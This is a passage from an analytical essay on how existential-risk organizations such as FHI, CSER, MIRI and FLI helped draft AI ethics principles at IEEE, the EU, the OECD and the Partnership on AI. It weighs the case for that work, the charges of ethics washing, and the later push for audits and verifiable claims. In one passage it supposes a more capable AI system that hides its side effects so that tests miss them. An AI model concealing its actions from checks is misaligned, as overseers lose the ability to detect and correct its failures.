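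Changes within a single text are more informative than comparisons between texts, because much else stays the same. Tallinn belonged to the EU group throughout, yet the group's passage on long-term risk shrank to a few lines. People from MIRI and FLI chaired IEEE's committee for both drafts, but IEEE published its first edition without their chapter. Taking part was evidently not enough to preserve the material on long-term risk.

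An organization may also leave out long-term risk on purpose. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk helped write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which is in the samples used by Hagendorff and by Jobin and colleagues. Counting mentions of long-term risk would score that paper as a failure, though its scope was deliberately limited to near-term technologies.

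### Hosts who already shared the concern

Even if principles mentioned long-term risk much more often when existential-risk organizations took part, their participation may not have been the reason. A host already worried about advanced AI would be more likely both to invite these organizations and to accept a clause on the subject.

Asilomar is the extreme case, since FLI both hosted the conference and was worried about long-term risk. IEEE is harder to judge because it may have wanted to cover superintelligence and looked for experts, or the experts may have proposed the subject. In Washington, officials had asked about safety and control before any of the existential-risk organizations replied.

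The OECD's later history fits this explanation best. It brought in people from the existential-risk organizations and added its rule on overriding AI systems only after ChatGPT had alarmed governments.

A fairer test of these organizations' influence would be a body that gave one of them a role for reasons unrelated to extinction. The nearest example is the United Nations, which chose FLI as a co-champion partly for balance. The Roadmap did not clearly mention long-term risk, despite FLI's involvement. This is one case, and FLI did not control the Roadmap's wording, but it is the case where the host's own interest in long-term risk is least likely to have distorted the result.

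## The case for working inside these bodies, and the case against

An existential-risk organization could join a drafting group to get a clause on superintelligence into the text, but researchers in and around these organizations also gave other reasons. They argued that early norms would last, that the contacts would be useful later, and that work on present problems would help people deal with more powerful AI. They published most of these arguments between 2018 and 2021, after many of their colleagues had joined, so they were partly justifying a choice already made.

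Some of them had taken part in these bodies. Stephen Cave, who wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, represented the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) in the Partnership on AI. Charlotte Stix coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI while writing with Matthijs Maas, who then joined the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

### Early norms

Stix and Maas argued in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) that people who wanted AI to be beneficial had limited time to influence policy. In a new field, officials have not yet settled how to describe the problem or which tools to use. Once they do, companies and agencies organize around those choices, which makes them harder to change. Stix and Maas also feared that the political mood would turn, or that people who saw AI as an arms race would organize faster.

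This is a good reason to sit on a committee only if early choices last and the ones that last help with long-term risk. There is fairly good evidence that early choices last. The EU's AI Act adopted five of the expert group's seven requirements, and its definition of AI is an updated version of one that an OECD subgroup began work on in 2018. The passages on long-term risk did not get far enough to be adopted, because the EU's experts cut theirs to a few lines and IEEE dropped its chapter. If early choices are hard to reverse, those cuts did more harm than they seemed to.

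The OECD's later history suggests that missing the first version of a text matters less when governments can easily amend it. In 2024 governments added a rule on overriding AI systems to the OECD principles, which they had adopted without one in 2019. Stix and Maas's best example of early success also did not last. They credit a group of scientists with laying the groundwork for the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

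In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, proposed that AI researchers should come to see benefiting society as part of their job. He hoped this attitude would be more durable than a text, since researchers would keep it as what was then long-term AI became near-term. He also expected some of them to start thinking about future generations, as many of the people worried about advanced AI had done.

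Baum supported this by pointing out that norms against slavery, racism and sexism have lasted. The comparison makes AI principles look more durable than it should, because those norms had mass movements and laws behind them. He gave no evidence of how many researchers move from caring about biased software to caring about extinction, and his argument depends heavily on that number.

### Contacts

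In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that collaborations, policies and research directions chosen now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. They also argued that people who work on privacy or bias could benefit from long-term researchers' forecasting and contingency planning.

The Chinese contacts are the best evidence for the first claim. Brian Tse translated OpenAI's Charter and went on to run an organization that takes part in talks between China and the West, and Cambridge's work with Yi Zeng continued for years. These ties took few resources and would have been hard to create quickly.

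Contacts with the heads of laboratories turned out to be weaker. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis were on the guest list at Asilomar in 2017, but neither signed the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause. Personal contact makes it easier to ask for something, but it does not make people agree to give up their company's lead. The scientists who opposed missile defences had contacts among policymakers and Soviet colleagues, but Stix and Maas stress that they also agreed on concrete policy goals. FLI's guests had agreed only on a list of principles that each could interpret differently.

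### Present problems and later ones

Most of these researchers relied on the argument that today's problems lead to tomorrow's. Baum's version has a technical part and a political part.

The technical part is that some research is useful for any AI. His example was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its co-author Dario Amodei told him in an interview that the same problems matter for present and future systems. Amodei also said that people from both camps had praised it. The political part is that making rules for present AI gives people the expertise they will need to write later ones. Lawyers who write about self-driving cars have to learn how the software works, and ministries that regulate it have to hire people who understand it.

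The technical claim assumes that a much more capable system would fail in roughly the same ways as present systems. Stix and Maas recognised that researchers disagree about this. Some regard the failures of existing systems as small demonstrations of what might go wrong later, while others think such extrapolation is unwarranted. A program that wrecks its surroundings in a simple game is a real example of careless side effects, but it does not try to hide what it has done. A test for side effects would not detect a system that tried to hide its actions.

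The political claim is easier to accept because it requires only that people learn. The EU's experience fits it fairly well, since CSER could support compulsory testing of ordinary high-risk products in 2020 in the hope that officials would extend the methods. Manicom (2024), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, notes that government policy now includes many of the short-term and long-term topics from a research agenda that FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, co-wrote almost ten years earlier. This is better evidence that the agenda's topics were well chosen than that anybody followed it.

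Carina Prunkl of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Jess Whittlestone of CFI offered a version that does not depend on superintelligence at all. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, pointed out that people use "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things:

- **Capabilities:** whether the concern is about existing AI or much more advanced systems.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects come soon or last far into the future.
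- **Certainty:** whether people understand the problem well or are speculating.
- **Extremity:** whether the harm could be very large.

Existing AI could have very long-lasting effects, which is a neglected possibility. A system that unfairly refuses loans to one group might widen a gap in wealth that persists for generations. People who care about justice now and people who care about the far future both have reason to prevent that. The argument is sound, but someone who joined a committee to prevent extinction would get much less from a rule on loans than this shared interest suggests.

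### Agreement on measures without agreement on reasons

Stix and Maas wanted the two camps to cooperate without first settling their disagreement. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people agree on a measure while leaving their reasons aside. It resembles Rawls's overlapping consensus, which Cambridge researchers had used to argue for cooperation with China. Stix and Maas thought this kind of agreement suitable when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent.

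They suggested four subjects: rules for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and protection of people from systems that quietly steer their beliefs. The last shows how the method works. A privacy campaigner opposes such systems because companies use them to exploit customers. Someone worried about the far future opposes them because a government could use them to fix its own values permanently. Both can support a law that makes companies disclose how their systems influence users, without either having to persuade the other.

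Stix and Maas also warned against public quarrels. In 2003 the prominent nanotechnologists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley argued in print about whether machines could build things molecule by molecule, and media coverage split the field into two hostile sides. The warning was apt, since Drexler later wrote a report on superintelligence for FHI. The comparison is limited, however, because the nanotechnologists disagreed about chemistry, while AI researchers also disagree about whose suffering should come first.

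They listed three weaknesses in their own proposal. An agreement may break when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, it may be too vague to act on. They contrasted a certification scheme that names safety tests a company can pass or fail with a statement that developers should ensure responsible AI. The vague statement hides the disagreement and changes nothing, which they called a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario".

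Most of the texts from 2016–2020 look like that scenario. Bostrom and a complete sceptic could both sign Asilomar's principle on catastrophic risks, and the OECD's principles did not specify which risks are unreasonable. The EU's plan for checks on high-risk products, which was a proposal for a law, came much closer to what Stix and Maas wanted.

Baum gave different advice, citing a legal scholar's suggestion that lawmakers phrase rules generally, for instance by requiring the AI design that is "more beneficial to society", so that the rules survive changes in the technology. But almost any company could claim to follow such a rule. Stix and Maas's preference for concrete measures is more convincing, even though lawmakers would have to update them more often.

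### The claim left unsaid

Taking part could mean saying less about extinction. Baum suggested that people concerned with either near-term or long-term AI would often do better to emphasize near-term issues, because researchers and officials cared more about them. FHI's reply to the White House in 2016 did not mention human extinction, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered only the next five years.

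Prunkl and Whittlestone gave nearly the opposite advice, asking researchers to state the assumptions behind their priorities. They praised Allan Dafoe's research agenda for GovAI because he stated that it focused on extreme risks, though they thought he could have explained his reasons further. They also showed how unstated assumptions waste time. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni had argued against Bostrom using a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI coming soon. The two sides actually disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

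Leaving the claim unsaid also hides something potential allies might want to know. Baum described how long-term ethics can look to outsiders. If every life counts equally and most lives are in the future, a problem that affects only people alive today is small beside one that could end humanity. He noted the irony that the same belief in equality that leads people to oppose racial bias can also lead someone to set it aside. A civil rights lawyer working with such a person on a fairness rule may reasonably wonder how long the cooperation will last.

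The best reply is that speaking plainly about long-term risks did not work. Thomas Metzinger put them into the EU's draft, and his colleagues removed nearly all the detail. The groups did not hide their views either, since anyone could read *Superintelligence* or FLI's list. But an official who read only FHI's submission would have learned that FHI wanted money for safety research, and not what it feared most.

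### Staff time and money

No existential-risk organization seems to have published how much time it spent on these bodies, so that time is hard to measure. The clearest waste was the IEEE chapter, which people from MIRI and FLI worked on through two drafts before IEEE dropped it. Money was probably a smaller problem, at least for FHI after its large 2018 grant. People who understood both AI and committees were scarcer, and FHI could not hire more of them after 2020.

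*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, gives some idea of what existential-risk organizations could have done instead of working inside these bodies. It examines how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several groups together into one community. It describes four ways the community developed and spread its ideas: careers advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. The list does not include serving on standards committees or expert groups.

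This suggests that the community grew mostly through its own efforts, and that its work on AI principles contributed little to that growth. But Ahmed and colleagues studied how people came to share certain beliefs, not how they influenced governments, and committees are a poor place to recruit.

Staying out of these bodies would also have had drawbacks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual world of their own, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. Working with engineers, lawyers and trade unionists was one of the few things that reduced this insularity. Even a wasted year at IEEE required MIRI to explain corrigibility, its term for a system's acceptance of correction, to people who had never heard of it.

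### Credibility lent to company-led ethics

A more serious objection, from critics of company-led ethics, was that respectable participants helped companies avoid laws. Wagner (2018) wrote in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that ethics had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'". He described a member of DeepMind's ethics team who kept telling a conference how ethical the company was while blaming the British government for a scandal in which DeepMind had received 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

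He did not reject ethics altogether. He proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethical initiative seriously. Two of the best-known texts that existential-risk organizations helped with, or had a member involved in, do unequally well against them:

| Wagner's condition | Asilomar principles | EU ethics guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Early and regular involvement of everyone with a stake | Invited guests; the public could comment or sign afterwards | 52 appointed members, and a public consultation on the draft |
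| Independent outside oversight | None | None; companies judge their own systems |
| Openness about why decisions were made | Method published, rejected versions not | Some disagreements noted, discussions mostly private |
| A stable list with reasons for choosing these values | A stable list, with no reasons given | Based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights |
| No replacement of legal rights | Not covered | Some rights treated as absolute |
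| A clear position on conflicts with the law | Not covered | AI must be lawful as well as ethical |

Wagner thought the Commission's plan failed many of these tests, but he wrote before its experts had published anything. Their final text satisfies his last two points fairly well, though not his demand for oversight. FLI's list does worse, which matters because FLI had full control over how it was made.

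Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, made the sharpest accusation. In The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), Ochigame argued that talk of "ethical AI" helped technology companies promote either no legal regulation or moderate regulation that hardly affects profits, and avoid restrictions or bans. Ochigame had spent 14 months in the group of Joichi Ito, the lab's director, and left after Ito admitted taking money from Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender.

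The main example came from the Partnership on AI, to which the Media Lab belonged. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a Californian law that expanded the use of software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such software because it learns from arrest records that reflect biased policing. They thought the draft treated this as a technical problem that better data could fix. One colleague wrote that universities and non-profits served a "legitimating function" in the Partnership, and that none of them, including the American Civil Liberties Union, had any power there.

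Ochigame's group urged Ito to resign from the Partnership and set up a rival alliance. Ito privately agreed that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab stayed. The Partnership's final statement added that many experts thought nobody should be jailed on a score alone without an individual hearing. Ochigame noted that this was an easy concession, because none of the Partnership's major companies sold the scoring software.

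The account is valuable because it quotes private messages, but it comes from one side of a bitter dispute. The colleague also exaggerated, since someone from the American Civil Liberties Union sat on the Partnership's board. The article does not mention FHI or FLI, but both were partners in the same body, and the argument about legitimacy applies to their names as much as to MIT's. Partners could also leave, as Access Now later did.

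The existential-risk organizations were more open to criticism on regulation itself. In 2016, FHI and MIRI warned the White House against regulating AI too soon or too broadly. They had their own reasons, but their warnings suited companies that wanted no regulation. Their record improved later. FLI campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, which belongs to Ochigame's third category, and CSER supported compulsory independent testing in 2020.

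Two papers offer good replies to the critics. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars and found that companies used ethics in considerably different ways, so deception does not explain all of these uses. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepted that companies abuse the word "ethics" but thought some critics had wrongly begun to treat moral philosophy itself as public relations, or as an ivory-tower distraction from political organizing. She defended moral philosophy as a way to examine which policies are right, including whether a company should regulate itself.

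Bietti's reply is a stronger defence of the philosophers at FHI and CFI than of their institutions' memberships, because one can think carefully about ethics without joining a partnership that companies founded. Wagner later moved to a more constructive position, co-writing *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* with Sylvie Delacroix (Delacroix and Wagner, 2021).

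### Resentment over present harms

Researchers who studied AI's present effects had complained about the attention to extinction before most of the principles existed. In 2016 Kate Crawford of Microsoft called the worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", in a passage that Baum quotes. She meant sexism and racism in software that sorts people and advertises to them, and she noted that the warnings had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Baum (2016) reported that many people in AI had reacted badly to talk of superintelligence.

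The complaint depends on attention being limited, so that what one group gains the other loses. There is little sign of this inside the drafting bodies. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appear in about 80% of the texts that Hagendorff reviewed, while long-term risk is rare. According to an FLI report that Baum cites, many speakers at the 2016 White House events also asked for more attention to short-term concerns. The critics lost some ground at FLI's own meeting, whose list of principles does not mention bias, but hardly anywhere else.

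Money and press coverage, the main subjects of Crawford's complaint, may be different. The available evidence does not show whether the funders of work on extinction would otherwise have paid for work on discrimination. Many of them came to AI out of concern for the far future, so they might well have spent the money on pandemics or nuclear war instead. Baum similarly wrote that, for people with this outlook, advanced AI competes with other potential catastrophes rather than with near-term AI.

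The bridging papers did not end the quarrel. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024) still described a "growing divide" between short-term and long-term work, though it considered both critical. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares manifestos from three groups with rival views of AI: people who fear an apocalypse and want technical research and global containment; people who want to speed AI up and regard regulation as a threat; and critical scholars who stress surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias. It treats these views as influences on government priorities. If this is right, the groups' reluctance to present their own view to officials mattered, though the manifestos were not written for the committees of 2016–2020.

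The meaning of "safety" is also disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a simple view on which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. On that view, a study of biased hiring software is safety research. They point out that this is in tension with the way many safety researchers and organizations talk about their field. The broad meaning helped FHI join the Partnership's work on safety-critical AI, but a bias researcher who later found that the field did not include her would have some reason to feel used.

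Critics have also become more precise. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but object to "longtermist abstractions" and talk of superintelligence, which they think weaken the governance of AI. Their disagreement is narrower than Crawford's, and closer to one that Stix and Maas's method could handle. *Contesting AI Safety*, a critical essay from Tech Policy Press, claims that the long-term camp's culture, as Ahmed and colleagues describe it, drives much of today's research and policymaking.

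### From principles to claims that outsiders can check

By 2020 several participants in these bodies had become dissatisfied with principles. In 2019 Whittlestone and other Cambridge researchers had argued that principles are too general to guide action when they conflict, as privacy and better medical predictions may, and that people should work on those conflicts directly. In 2020 a much larger group proposed a different remedy.

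*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) began from much the same complaint as the critics, that principles do not bind anyone, that it is often unclear what following them would involve, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a company has done so. The paper acknowledged that this had led to accusations of ethics washing, and that Western academics and company employees had written many of the principles, which therefore did not necessarily represent humanity's values.

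The report grew out of a workshop in April 2019. By one count, eight of its 59 authors had posts at CSER or FHI, ten at OpenAI and four at the Partnership on AI; one person is in two of these groups. Stix and Yoshua Bengio were also authors. Two of the five lead authors, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, were from CSER and had advised the EU's expert group. Most authors did not necessarily endorse every part of the report.

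"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" centers on verifiable claims, which are statements that evidence could show to be false or likely to be true. "We take safety seriously" does not qualify, but "An outside team spent a month trying to make this system give dangerous advice, and here are its results" comes much closer. The paper compares AI with air travel, where passengers rely on technology, laws and institutions rather than an aircraft maker's advertisements. It adds that then-recent crashes showed that even this system needs constant attention.

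They made ten recommendations under three headings:

- **Institutions:** audits by third parties, exercises in which people attack a system to find its flaws ("red teaming"), rewards for reporting bias and safety problems, and shared records of incidents.
- **Software:** records that let an investigator trace what a system did, research on how systems reach their results, and methods that protect personal data during training.
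- **Hardware:** secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power behind a project, and computing power for academics so that they can test companies' claims.

This brought the discussion back to the race between developers that had worried FHI for years. One question in the report is how a developer can verify that its competitors are following best practice. Suppose, in a simple example that is not from the report, that a laboratory gains 3 if it and its rival are both careful, loses 2 if it is careful while the rival cuts corners, and gets 0 if it cuts corners itself. If *p* is the probability that the rival is careful, being careful is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2, which is better than 0 only when *p* is above 0.4. A rival's signature on a list of principles may hardly change *p*, because a careless laboratory can sign as easily as a careful one. A good audit could raise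 *p* a great deal, or show that the rival is cutting corners.

Verification helps only if a laboratory would prefer to be careful when others are. If it would gain more by cutting corners while its rival was careful, it would do so even when certain of the rival's good behaviour, and only a penalty would stop it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that verification would not be enough, that some important claims cannot be verified, and that governments and standards bodies also had to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

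The report shares some weaknesses of earlier principles. Its recommendations were voluntary, and the largest group of authors worked for a company that would judge its own compliance. It concentrated on safety, security, fairness and privacy, so a reader could agree with all ten proposals without thinking about the loss of human control. But the proposals met Stix and Maas's test far better than most earlier principles had, because people who disagree about superintelligence can still agree on whether a company has let an auditor in.
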